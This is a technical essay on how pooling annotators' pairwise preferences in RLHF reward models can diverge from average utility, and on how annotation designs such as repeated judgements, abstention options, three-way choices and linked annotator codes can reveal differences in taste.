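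Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled reward can rank responses differently from average utility, even when the majority agrees with average utility on every pair. For instance, suppose 60% of people assign utilities 4, 1 and 0 to responses A, B and C, and the other 40% assign 0, 2 and 1. Average utility ranks them A, B, C, at 2.4, 1.4 and 0.4, and a majority agrees on every pair. But A beats each of the others 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and C always, for an average of 70%. B's higher average win rate puts it first in the pooled reward.

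Under mild conditions, the pooled reward ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from each response's average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. These assumptions are plausible for momentary errors but much less plausible for differences in taste, because some responses divide people and others don't.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. These users mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Because they are the majority, a reward model trained on everyone's pooled preferences favours leaving the information out, even though other students need it. A perfectly representative set of annotators would not prevent this as long as most of them were well off.

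Their experiment with real data pools labels made under different objectives, rather than labels from people with different preferences. In a dataset from Anthropic, annotators judged some pairs by which response was more helpful and honest, and others by which was less harmful. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness labels 3.7%, and the one trained on both 25.1%. So pooling produced a compromise that annotators were never asked to make. But the experiment didn't measure average utility independently, so it can't show how far the compromise was from that target.

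### The ranking depends on which pairs people saw

The Borda count, unlike average utility, depends on how a developer samples pairs, because $D$ is part of its definition. If the plain, one-joke and two-joke answers are equally common in the data, the pooled reward ranks them in that order, which is also the order of their average utilities. Suppose instead that the plain and two-joke answers each make up 40% of the sample and the one-joke answer 20%. The two-joke answer's win over the plain answer then counts for more, and the ranking reverses even though nobody's preferences have changed. The margins are tiny in both cases.

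In an example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups judge three responses, the first two of which have average rewards of 4.5 and 5. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the pooled ranking of the first two, so the one with the lower average reward ranks higher. The pooled ranking depends on how often each response is sampled, however much data there is, so adding a response to the comparison set can also reverse a ranking.

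Noisier annotators can make the pooled ranking more accurate. With the three responses sampled equally, the pooled model ranks the first two incorrectly at the usual noise level but correctly when everyone's noise doubles. Noise moves choice probabilities towards 50%, where the logistic curve is straighter, so averaging across annotators distorts the ranking less.

Shirali and colleagues also tested this on real data from Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a car, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers split respondents into Republicans, Democrats and a small group with no leaning, and used a logit model to infer each group's reward for each answer. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. But when all four answers were sampled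 equally, the Borda count ranked the third answer highest, although it was each group's second or third choice. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the Borda winner. The researchers report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

This is good evidence that opinions in a real population can be divided enough for the choice of pairs to matter. It is weaker evidence about reward models, because the respondents were reporting their own plans, not comparing texts, and the calculation assigns the same rewards to everyone in a political group. A shift of a fifth is also fairly large, though annotation projects that draw responses from different models could easily differ by that much.

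The same issue affects public leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous language models, ranks the models with a pooled Bradley–Terry fit, as Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. A model's rank can therefore depend on which opponents it faces, even when its answers stay the same.

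### How much a decided person counts

Real reward models don't have a free reward for each response. They compute rewards from features, and this leads to a different description of the pooled estimate. Let person $i$ value a response at $\beta_i \cdot \phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ is a list of features and $\beta_i$ the person's tastes, and let $X$ be the difference in features between two responses. The pooled coefficients $\hat\beta$ then satisfy

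$$\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X \cdot \hat\beta)\,X\big] = \mathbb{E}_i\,\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X \cdot \beta_i)\,X\big].$$

Proposition 1 of Aouad and colleagues assumes that $X$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. For such variables a standard identity, Stein's lemma, turns $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(X \cdot \beta)X]$ into $\Sigma\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(X \cdot \beta)]$. Applying it to both sides and cancelling $\Sigma$ gives

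$$\hat\beta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_i\big[w_i\,\beta_i\big], \qquad w_i = \mathbb{E}_X\big[p_i(X)\,(1 - p_i(X))\big],$$

where $p_i(X)$ is the probability that person $i$ picks the first response. The weight $w_i$ is the average variance of that person's choices. On a pair where someone would choose 60/40 the variance is 0.24, and on one where they would choose 95/5 it is about 0.05. So the more decided people are, the more the pooled estimate discounts their utilities.

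The joke example works the same way. If differences in a single feature follow a standard normal distribution, and its coefficient is 1 for 70% of people and −4 for the rest, the weights are 0.207 and 0.091. The weighted sum is 0.7 × 0.207 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.091 × 4, or about +0.035, whereas the true average coefficient is −0.5. If differences in the feature were only a quarter as large, the weights would be 0.246 and 0.207, and the weighted sum would have the correct sign.

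Aouad and colleagues overstate the result when they say that people with almost no variance in their choices are ignored in the limit. As $\beta_i$ grows, $w_i$ shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of $\beta_i$, so the product $w_i\beta_i$ levels off at a fixed size instead of vanishing. In the example, the size of this product is 0.365 for a person with coefficient −4 and 0.207 for a person with coefficient 1, so the first person has less than twice as much influence as the second, instead of four times as much.

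When a developer averages separately fitted rewards, careful annotators have an advantage, which pooling limits. Pooling similarly limits the influence of people who care deeply, so whether this is a fault depends on why a person chooses consistently.

### When neglected differences only shrink the coefficients

Econometricians worked on a milder version of this problem in the 1980s. Their question was what happens to a binary choice model when the analyst leaves out something that matters. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, retraces an argument by Yatchew and Griliches from 1985. Suppose utility depends on two independent variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the analyst omits $x_2$. Its contribution joins the random term and makes it more variable. Because the model fixes the size of the random term, the coefficient on $x_1$ has to shrink, by approximately the factor

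$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \beta_2^2\,\mathrm{var}(x_2)/C^2}},$$

where $C = \pi/\sqrt{3} \approx 1.81$ is the standard deviation of logistic noise.

In Cramer's 100 simulations of 3,000 observations each, the formula predicted that the coefficient would fall from 1.00 to 0.70, and on average it fell to 0.66. The small extra drop occurred because the new random term was no longer logistic. The average effect of $x_1$ on the choice probability was 0.129 with or without $x_2$. Omitting a variable that is independent of the others therefore leaves average effects intact, and because it shrinks all the remaining coefficients by the same factor, it also preserves their relative sizes. This would be harmless for RLHF, because the ranking of responses stays the same and the developer can undo the shrinkage by retuning the penalty $\tau$.

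Differences in taste do not behave like an omitted variable. Ruud gave conditions in 1983 under which a model with the wrong noise distribution still recovers all coefficients up to a common factor. Normally distributed features satisfy the key assumption, but Cramer (2005), in *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model*, quotes Ruud's own admission that it was "too restrictive to be generally applicable". The argument also needs choices to depend on the features through one weighted sum shared by everybody, and people with different tastes use different sums.

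A person's departure from the average taste $\bar\beta$ contributes $X \cdot (\beta_i - \bar\beta)$ to the utility gap. This acts like extra noise, but it grows with the difference in the features people disagree about. Suppose everyone has coefficient 1 on accuracy, while half have coefficient 3 on length and half have −1, so both features have an average coefficient of 1. With independent standard normal features, Proposition 1 implies that the pooled model gives length only about half the weight of accuracy. Retuning $\tau$ can't correct this, because the policy is trading length against accuracy at the wrong rate.

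The tastes in this example are symmetric around their average. Aouad and colleagues propose replacing the usual loss with the sign estimator, which assumes this symmetry. The ordinary pooled fit is still wrong here, even though the tastes are symmetric.

Differences in annotators' consistency can distort the ratios too. By Proposition 1, the ratios stay the same if these differences are unrelated to the features and the features are normally distributed, because everyone's coefficients point in the same direction. Simulations in Guggisberg (2018), *Misspecified Discrete Choice Models and Huber-White Standard Errors*, show how much the ratios can change otherwise. The true coefficients were −2 and 1. With 500 people choosing between two options, a logit that ignored a large random effect approached −1.20 and 0.54, so the first attribute still looked about twice as important as the second.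 A logit that ignored large differences in the variance of the noise approached −0.80 and 0.75, so the two attributes looked almost equally important.

Guggisberg also derives conditions under which the misspecified model at least gets the sign of a coefficient right, and describes them as easily satisfied. These conditions cannot cover lopsided tastes like those in the joke example, where the model got the sign wrong.

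### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz and colleagues ask how bad the outcome could be for the worst possible population. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all annotators choose by a logit with the same scale $\mu$. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means that no permitted policy has a higher average utility than the method's policy.

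Their central quantity compares the slope of the logistic curve at zero with its average slope between 0 and $\mu$:

$$\delta(\mu) = \frac{\mu}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\mu}}{1 - e^{-\mu}}.$$

This is 1.08 at $\mu = 1$ (where the curve is almost straight), 2.5 at $\mu = 5$ and 5.0 at $\mu = 10$. If each person supplies only one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below $\delta(\mu)$.

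The proof constructs a population in which the choices carry no information. At $\mu = 5$, 2.5% of people assign utility 1 to a special response and 0 to every other response, while everyone else assigns 0 to the special response and 0.01 to every other. The few strong preferences balance the many weak ones, so every comparison splits 50/50. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025 and the others just under 0.01, but no amount of data could identify it.

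| Method | Policy free to change | Policy must stay near the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward (RLHF or DPO) | between about $\mu$ and $\mu^2/4$ for large $\mu$ | can grow exponentially with $\mu$, or without limit if the two responses in a pair are not sampled independently |
| Nash learning | $\delta(\mu)$ | $\delta(\mu)$ |

Nash learning from human feedback skips the reward and searches for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average, which is a version of the maximal lottery. Since this policy at least ties with the one that has the highest average utility, its own average utility can't be very far below that. This gives Nash learning the best possible guarantee, but only for the worst case. In the original choice between two jokes and none, the two-joke answer wins 51.7% of comparisons, so Nash learning would also select it.

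The exponential result for pooled rewards comes from a mismatch between the responses compared in the data and those the policy writes. Suppose almost every comparison involves a popular response C, which the starting model almost never writes. The penalty for drifting from that model keeps C rare, so the policy mainly chooses between A and B, whose rewards depend on how often each beats C. Suppose also that most people give C utility 1, A utility $1/\mu$ and B utility 0, while a tiny minority gives B utility 1 and both A and C utility 0. At $\mu = 10$, a minority of 0.02% is enough to make B beat C more often than A does. The pooled reward then favours B, although A's average utility is 500 times higher.

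A developer can avoid this particular problem by collecting comparisons between responses generated by the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be in that case.

These distortion ratios can be large even when the loss in utility is small. In the 50/50 example, a distortion of 2.5 is a loss of 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding 1 to everyone's utilities wouldn't change any choices, but it would lower the ratio to about 1.015. The ratio therefore depends on where zero utility is set, which comparisons don't determine. The bounds are most useful for showing that the problem gets worse when utility gaps are large relative to noise, or when the comparisons are unlike the choices the policy will face.

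### Whether a richer reward model helps

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* examines how much it helps to make a misspecified model more flexible. It splits the excess loss, which is the cross-entropy loss beyond that of a predictor that uses the true win rates, exactly into two parts. The embedding loss comes from features that fail to distinguish responses that people do distinguish, and the agreement cost comes from win rates that no single reward can reproduce.

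The three joke answers show both embedding loss and agreement cost. A feature that records only whether an answer contains a joke gives the one-joke and two-joke answers the same reward. The model then predicts an even split between them instead of 52.9%, which is embedding loss, but it fits the comparison of jokes against no jokes exactly. A feature that counts the jokes removes the embedding loss, but the model must then fit the preference cycle among the three answers. No reward can do this exactly, and the resulting error is agreement cost.

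The paper measured both parts on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers. As the number of feature dimensions grew, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number. A reward function doesn't have to use extra features, so with unlimited data and no restriction on the function, adding them can't raise the lowest achievable loss. The total presumably rose at high dimensions because of limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the reward function. The more robust finding is that once features are rich enough, most of the remaining error comes from disagreement, which a larger network can't remove.

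A low excess loss doesn't prove that the reward is good, either. When the data contain only the plain and two-joke answers, the pooled model fits the 51.7% exactly, so its excess loss is zero, but it assigns a higher reward to the answer with the lower average utility.

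## Collecting choices that can reveal how annotators differ

A better method of fitting can't correct the pooled reward if the data don't show how people differ. In the earlier choice between an answer with two jokes (A) and the plain answer (B), 70% of people value the jokes at +1 and 30% at −4. A wins 51.7% of comparisons, although its average utility relative to B is −0.5. In a population where everybody values the jokes at +0.07, A also wins 51.7% of comparisons, but its average utility relative to B is +0.07. If each annotator answers once and nobody records who answered, the two populations produce the same data, however many annotators take part.

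Shirali and colleagues prove that, with at least two responses and two types of user, no method can learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. This holds for any continuous function linking utility gaps to choice probabilities. They also show that methods that minimise an average loss over data points, such as maximum likelihood, cannot consistently estimate the variance of people's utility gaps from anonymous data, so a developer cannot use them to correct the pooled reward for how much people differ.

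Both results allow each type of user to have any reward for any response. A developer can get around them by collecting more informative choices, assuming that rewards depend on features in a regular way, or both.

### Asking the same annotator twice

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out what annotators' answers about a single pair can reveal, without assuming a logit or any other utility model. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Let $m_i$ be the average answer that annotator $i$ would give if they could judge the pair afresh many times. The mean of $m_i$ over annotators, $\mu$, is A's winning margin. Its variance, $\tau$, measures persistent disagreement, meaning differences between annotators that remain once each person's own wavering averages out. (This $\tau$ has nothing to do with the price of drifting in the RLHF objective.)

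Suppose an annotator judges the pair twice and the two answers, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, are independent for that annotator. Their product then averages $m_i^2$, so across annotators

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y_1, Y_2) = \mathbb{E}[m_i^2] - \mu^2 = \tau.$$

Two answers differ when their product is −1. One annotator therefore gives two different answers with probability $(1 - \mathbb{E}[m_i^2])/2$, and two different annotators disagree with probability $(1 - \mu^2)/2$. The second probability is larger by $\tau/2$.

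For the jokes, $m_i$ is 0.46 for the 70% and −0.96 for the 30%, which makes $\tau$ about 0.43. Two different annotators disagree 49.9% of the time, while the same annotator changes their answer on 28.6% of repeats. If everyone valued the jokes at +0.07, both rates would be 49.9%, so repeats distinguish this mixed population from a uniform one.

A's share and the rate of changed answers still don't determine average utility. In a third population, half the people value the jokes at +1.69 and half at −1.45. This population matches the first on both measures, but its average utility has the opposite sign.

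| | 70% at +1, 30% at −4 | Everyone at +0.07 | 50% at +1.69, 50% at −1.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share of choices | 51.7% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Same annotator changes answer | 28.6% | 49.9% | 28.6% |
| Same annotator picks A three times out of three | 27% | 14% | 30% |
| Average utility of A relative to B | −0.5 | +0.07 | +0.12 |

A third answer would separate them. A population of two types has three unknowns (the size of one group and the two utilities), and three answers per person supply three equations. More types require more answers. People who nearly always choose the same way are the hardest to measure. Someone who picks B 98% of the time and someone who picks it 99.9% of the time will usually give the same three answers, but their utilities are about −4 and −7.

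Shirali and colleagues use pairs of choices from one annotator to improve DPO. They estimate the variance of people's utility gaps by dividing the variance of their choice probabilities, $\tau/4$, by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average gap. They then add a term to the DPO likelihood that accounts for the logistic curve's curvature. This works well when people's gaps are close together, but for the jokes they are too far apart. The corrected equation has solutions near +0.12 and −2, while the true average gap is −0.5.

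Memory is a more practical problem. An annotator who recognises a pair may repeat the earlier answer, so the two answers are no longer independent, and the developer would mistake the repetition for a stable taste. If everyone valued the jokes at +0.07 but copied their first answer 43% of the time, they would change their answers on 28.6% of repeats, the same rate as the 70/30 population. Leaving several days between repeats and mixing them with new items should help. Swapping the order of the responses should also help, because an annotator who habitually picks the one on the left would otherwise appear to have a stable taste.

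Even a clean estimate of $\tau$ doesn't explain why annotators disagree. Saravanan and colleagues point out that stable differences may come from different values or from different interpretations of the instructions. Clearer instructions might remove the differences in interpretation, and developers should not want to personalise a model to them.

### Letting annotators decline to choose

Saravanan and colleagues assume that annotators without a preference toss a fair coin when the interface forces them to choose. A 50/50 split could then mean that everyone wavers between the responses, that two equal camps hold firm opposing views, or that nobody has a preference. If $\alpha$ is the share of judgements in which the annotator has no strict preference, anonymous forced choices imply only that

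$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

These limits allow almost anything when the vote is close. With A's share at 51.7%, $\alpha$ could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.97.

Asking an annotator the same question repeatedly can't show whether they are tossing a coin or wavering, because both produce equally inconsistent answers. An option to abstain lets a developer measure $\alpha$ directly, but it can't separate stable tastes from wavering among annotators who do choose. Measuring both $\alpha$ and that split requires repeated questions as well as an option to abstain.

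Saravanan and colleagues illustrate this with simulated questions for which the developer should either average out noise, personalise, or ask for clarification, with overall vote shares matched across the three situations. A rule that used only anonymous choices did little better than guessing. Rules that used either repeats or abstentions alone mixed up some of the situations, while a rule that used both reliably chose the right action. The simulated annotators followed the model's assumptions, so the experiment confirms the algebra but gives no evidence about how real annotators behave.

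The assumption that annotators without a preference choose at random is the most fragile. They may well favour the longer response or the one on the left, in which case forced choices also give the wrong direction for the overall preference. An abstain button introduces its own bias, because tired annotators can use it to avoid making a comparison. A single button also groups together people who find the responses equally good, people who find them impossible to compare, and people who refuse to judge. Separate buttons for "equally good", "equally bad" and "cannot judge" would be easy to add and would distinguish these answers.

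Developers don't have to discard ties. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) extends the Bradley–Terry model to include them. But the model treats a tie as information about the utility gap, so it is unsuitable for cases where an annotator abstained because they could not follow the prompt.

### What variation in features can reveal

So far each pair has stood alone. If utility is a weighted sum of known features, choices about one pair also carry information about others. Person $i$'s utility gap is then $\beta_i \cdot X$, with tastes $\beta_i$ and feature differences $X$ as before. For small differences, the share of people who choose the first response is

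$$P(X) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\beta_i \cdot X]}{4} - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(\beta_i \cdot X)^3]}{48} + \dots$$

The linear term contains the average taste, so under these assumptions anonymous binary choices reveal average utility if the developer can vary the features in small steps. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because that result allows the reward for each response to be unrelated to its features.

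In the joke example, an answer with one joke wins only 47.1% of comparisons with the plain answer, which is the right direction. But small differences take many comparisons to detect, about 10,000 to distinguish a 49% share from an even split at two standard errors. Jokes also come in whole numbers, so the difference can't be smaller than one joke, and a developer who doesn't know how strong people's tastes are can't tell whether that is small enough.

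The expansion contains only odd powers, because the logistic curve is symmetric around its midpoint. The variance of tastes is an even power, so it never appears. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) gives a simple case. If half of the annotators have tastes $\beta$ and the other half have the opposite tastes $-\beta$, every pair splits 50/50, just as it would if all the annotators were indifferent.

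They fix this by offering three responses and asking for the best. Suppose half of the annotators value a long answer 2 units above a short one, half value it 2 units below, and all of them see one long answer and two short ones of equal quality. Those who prefer long answers pick the long one with probability $e^2/(e^2+2)$, or 79%, and the others pick it 6% of the time. The long answer gets 42.5% of choices overall, compared with a third if nobody cared about length. The third response helps because it moves the choice off the midpoint of the logistic curve, where opposite tastes would cancel.

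The general theorem comes from Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*. They prove that choices can determine the whole distribution of tastes, without the analyst assuming that it is normal or has any other particular shape. Earlier results had relied on a feature that varies over an enormous range, while this one needs only local variation. As Chidambaram and colleagues restate it, the theorem has four conditions:

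- each person chooses among at least three options;
- the features of every option can vary freely in a region around zero;
- people's tastes are unrelated to the options they see;
- the distribution of tastes does not have extremely heavy tails.

The theorem also assumes logit noise, and the interpretation of the length example depends on that assumption. If the two short answers are nearly identical, an annotator's random reactions to them will probably be similar. The long answer could then be chosen close to half the time even if no annotator preferred longer or shorter answers.

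### Two binary choices can replace one choice among three

Chidambaram and colleagues, who subtitle their paper *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, claim that the negative result holds for any finite number of binary choices per user. Their proof covers only one choice per user, and their own example contradicts the claim when each user makes two. If each annotator chooses between a long and a short answer in two different pairs, an annotator picks the same length both times 79% of the time in the population with opposite tastes of +2 and −2, but 50% of the time in the population that doesn't care about length.

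Under the same conditions on features, noise and tastes, this holds in general. The probability that one person chooses the first response in both pairs is $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\beta_i \cdot X)\,\sigma(\beta_i \cdot X')]$. Its expansion includes the term

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(\beta_i \cdot X)(\beta_i \cdot X')]}{16},$$

which reveals how tastes vary and how they go together. Products of two odd powers supply all the missing even powers. Together with the odd powers from single choices, they determine the whole distribution. A developer can therefore keep the familiar two-response interface as long as it records which choices came from the same annotator.

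Econometricians call such records panel data. In 1998 David Revelt and Kenneth Train used them to estimate a mixed logit of households' choices between more and less efficient appliances. The model holds each household's tastes fixed across its choices, so the probability of a sequence is

$$\int \prod_t P(y_t \mid \beta)\, f(\beta)\, d\beta,$$

where $y_t$ is the household's $t$-th choice and $f$ is the distribution of tastes. Treating the choices as unrelated would mean averaging over $f$ separately for each one, which discards the information that links them.

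Transport researchers can sometimes learn how tastes vary from one binary choice per person because their data include prices. Nobody prefers a higher fare, so no two travellers can have exactly opposite tastes, and the odd powers are then enough to determine the distribution of tastes. Ordinary annotation has no attribute that everyone is known to prefer less of. Adding a waiting time or a payment to some comparisons would help determine the distribution and also help express utilities in a common unit.

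The experiments of Chidambaram and colleagues are consistent with this. In one, they simulated annotators with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, who each made one choice between descriptive phrases. When annotators chose among three phrases, the method predicted the preferences of the two opposite groups with 58% accuracy for each, compared with 52% and 55% with binary choices. Accuracy for the third group fell slightly, from 65% to 63%. Models trained on plentiful data with the true group labels reached 71–77%, so one choice among three still missed much of the structure. Choosing among three phrases also requires more reading than a binary choice, so the comparison somewhat favors it.

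In the other experiment, each simulated user gave binary answers to 32 survey questions, following the opinions of people in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico or Pakistan. The method came within three percentage points of the models given the true nationalities. But a single model fitted to everyone was nearly as accurate, so these data don't show a large benefit from separating the groups.

Learning one person's tastes is much harder than learning the distribution of tastes. Chidambaram and colleagues show that an analyst can solve for a person's $\beta_i$ from their exact choice probabilities on sufficiently different pairs, provided there are at least as many pairs as features. This might be feasible with five features, but with the 4,096 dimensions inside LLaMA 7B, an annotator would have to judge thousands of pairs, and a single answer to each would give only a rough idea of the probabilities.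 A developer who wants to study differences in taste should therefore start with a short list of features that people can recognise, such as length, tone and level of detail.

### Planning who judges what

The easiest improvement is to store a code identifying the annotator with every choice, so that analysts can link each annotator's answers. Without these codes, analysts cannot use methods that need linked choices, and nobody can reconstruct the links later.

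For a fixed number of judgements, collecting more from each annotator reveals how people differ but makes the estimated average less precise. Suppose a developer can pay for 10,000 judgements on pairs that all pose the same question as the joke example. With one judgement per annotator, the standard error of A's overall share is 0.5 percentage points. With 1,000 annotators judging ten pairs each, it rises to 1.1 points, because answers from the same person are correlated. The second dataset estimates the average about as precisely as 2,100 independent judgements would, but the first cannot show how people differ. Varying the questions weakens the correlation and reduces the loss of precision. Ten to thirty varied choices from each of many annotators seems a sensible starting point for describing a population, but personalised rewards need more choices per person.

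Some items should go to several annotators, because if everyone judges different pairs, a difference between two annotators' answers may only reflect the pairs they saw. A calibration set can combine this overlap with repeats if every item gets two well-separated answers from one annotator and one answer from another. The average $\tau$ over the items is then twice the difference between the rate at which two annotators disagree with each other and the rate at which one annotator's repeated answers disagree.

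Measuring $\tau$ separately for each item would take far too many judgements. Even if A's overall share were already known, about 330 annotators would have to judge the joke pair twice to estimate its $\tau$ to within 0.1, at two standard errors. Under the worst-case guarantees that Saravanan and colleagues derive, it could take over 15,000 repeated pairs to decide whether one pair's $\tau$ and $\alpha$ lie above or below chosen thresholds, when both are at least 0.1 away from them. But about 700 items like the joke pair, with three answers each, would be enough to estimate the average $\tau$ to within 0.1. This would take roughly 2,100 judgements, or 2% of a project with 100,000.

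Pairs should be assigned to annotators at random as far as possible. Both the theorem and the panel methods assume that people's tastes are unrelated to the pairs they see. A project that sends medical questions to nurses breaks this assumption, as does one where users rate answers to their own prompts. In the first case, the analyst can't tell whether nurses like cautious answers or medical questions need them. If expertise is essential, assigning the medical questions randomly among the nurses and having everybody judge some general items would still allow some comparison of annotators.

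Rankings are an efficient addition when annotators have to read several responses anyway. A ranking of three responses contains one annotator's choice of the best and their choice between the other two, so it supplies both ternary and linked data. However, people may be less careful about the lower places than about the top one.

Background questions help when they identify the people who differ. If one question separated the 70% who like jokes from the 30% who don't, single anonymous choices within each group would be enough to estimate the utilities, +1 and −4. An imperfect question helps little. If it places 80% of each group correctly, fitting a separate logit to each apparent group and averaging the results by group size gives +0.06, hardly better than the pooled estimate of +0.07. Demographic questions rarely predict taste in writing that well, so they can supplement linked choices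 but shouldn't replace them.

### Pairs with an obvious winner

Designers of choice surveys watch for dominant options, which are at least as good as every alternative on every attribute. For example, a route that is faster and cheaper dominates one that is slower and more expensive. *Detecting dominance in stated choice data and accounting for dominance-based scale differences* (Bliemer, Rose and Chorus, 2017) found that dominant options are very common in surveys that nobody has checked for them. If routes are described by time and cost, with four levels of each, 72% of the possible pairs contain a dominant option.

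These pairs are misleading because people choose much more consistently than the logit model predicts. In a survey of 360 people, one question offered two equally fast routes that cost $3 and $2. The researchers' assumed coefficients implied that 23% would take the more expensive route, but only 1.1% did. *Detecting dominancy and accounting for scale differences when using stated choice data* (Bliemer, Rose and Chorus, 2015), an earlier version of the study, gives two reasons. The choice is easy, so people make few errors, and people who disagree about how much a dollar matters still agree that paying less is better, so their differences in taste don't affect the choice.

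A logit fitted to all the questions together can only fit this near-unanimity with larger coefficients. Bliemer and colleagues simulated 2,500 travellers who always took a dominant route when there was one and otherwise chose according to a logit with a value of time of $10 an hour. When about 70% of the questions had a dominant route, the estimated coefficients were too large. The implied value of time also differed significantly from $10, though it remained plausible. With a random design that had no dominant routes, both estimates were close to the true values.

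In annotation, a correct and clear response usually dominates a wrong and muddled one. The developer learns almost nothing from such pairs about how annotators differ, and including them makes everyone appear more decided about matters of taste than they are. Transport researchers normally delete such pairs because they already know that travellers prefer low fares. A reward model, however, has to learn that correct answers are better than wrong ones, so a developer should keep obvious pairs for training but allow them a separate scale, and leave them out when measuring differences in taste. Bliemer and colleagues similarly let the scale rise as one option comes closer to dominating the other.

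Finding dominant responses automatically is harder than finding dominant routes, because the analyst must know which direction everyone prefers on each attribute. The analyst can reasonably assume a shared preference for factual accuracy, but not for length or humour. Creating pairs with a real trade-off is easier, for instance by having a language model write two correct answers, one brief and one thorough. The trade-offs should vary in size, because small differences are best for learning average tastes, while larger ones separate people with opposing tastes more clearly.

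Survey designers sometimes include a dominant option to check that respondents are paying attention. A Danish study of the value of travel time discarded all the answers of anyone who failed one such check. That rule looks too strict, given the survey by Bliemer and colleagues. In it, 51 of the 360 respondents chose a dominated route at least once, but 40 of them did so only once, mostly near the end, when they were probably tired. Discarding all 51 would have removed 14% of the sample. Bliemer and colleagues suggest placing such checks last, because a silly question may make people take the rest of the survey less seriously.

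### What linking choices costs in privacy

Estimating persistent disagreement requires knowing that two answers came from the same person, but not who that person is. A random code for each annotator is enough, and the company that pays the annotators can store the key linking codes to names separately from the choices. But a code doesn't make a long record anonymous. Dozens of judgements about politics, religion or health can reveal a person's views, and a few background answers such as age, occupation and region may be enough to identify them.

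The developer can limit this risk by linking each annotator's choices only for as long as the analysis requires. The calibration set needs links only between two answers to the same item, so annotators could receive a new code for every item. Estimating a distribution of tastes requires links across a batch of perhaps twenty choices, after which the code can change. Only personalised rewards require a lasting profile, and annotators should have to agree to that separately. The developer could publish counts of how often annotators changed their answers. Other researchers could use these to estimate $\tau$ without seeing anyone's record, but they could not fit a new model of individual tastes.

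## Separating differences in taste from differences in consistency

Choices linked to annotators show that people differ, but not whether they want different things or just choose more or less consistently. Suppose separate logits for three annotators give these coefficients:

| Annotator | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 1 | −0.5 |

The third annotator prefers shorter answers and the other two prefer longer ones, which is a difference in taste. The second annotator's coefficients are three times the first's. This could mean stronger preferences or less noise, because choices identify only the product of taste and scale. Choice modellers call either case a difference in scale and treat two people's tastes as the same when their coefficients have the same ratios.

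*How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* describes an experiment that avoids this ambiguity. One person repeatedly picked the redder of two coloured boxes on a screen. The experimenters knew how much red each box contained, so the coefficient on redness measured only how reliably the person could see the difference. Nobody can independently measure the appeal of an answer.

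A careful person can also look inconsistent when the model leaves out features that matter to them, as Hess and Train note in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* (2017). If a model includes accuracy and length but not humour, an annotator who judges answers mainly by their humour will have small coefficients on both, however carefully they choose.

### What unequal consistency does to the pooled reward

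Suppose all annotators have the same tastes, but half have scale 1 and half have scale 3. The last column shows the reward gap for someone with the average scale of 2.

| True gap | Better response wins, scale 1 | Better response wins, scale 3 | Overall | Pooled reward gap | Gap at average scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 64.6% | 59.8% | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 95.3% | 84.2% | 1.67 | 2 |
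| 2 | 88.1% | 99.8% | 93.9% | 2.74 | 4 |

When the true reward gap between two responses is small, the pooled gap is about the true gap times the annotators' average scale. When the true gap is large, the consistent annotators hardly ever err, so nearly all votes for the worse response come from the less consistent half. The pooled gap then grows only as fast as it would with that half alone, and approaches the true gap plus log 2.

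This compression never reverses the order of a pair, because both groups pick the better response more than half the time. It also doesn't change the pooled ranking of a larger set if both groups see the same mix of pairs, since a response with higher utility wins more often against any opponent. But when the true gap is ten times as large, the pooled gap is only about seven times as large, so the policy gives large improvements too little weight relative to small ones. Retuning the penalty $\tau$ can't correct this, because it rescales all gaps equally.

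The ranking can be wrong if the groups see different pairs. Suppose responses A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0. If the scale-1 annotators compare A with C, and the scale-3 annotators compare B with C, the fitted rewards relative to C are 2 for A and 3 for B, which ranks B above A. A developer could easily cause this by sending the closest pairs to the most careful annotators.

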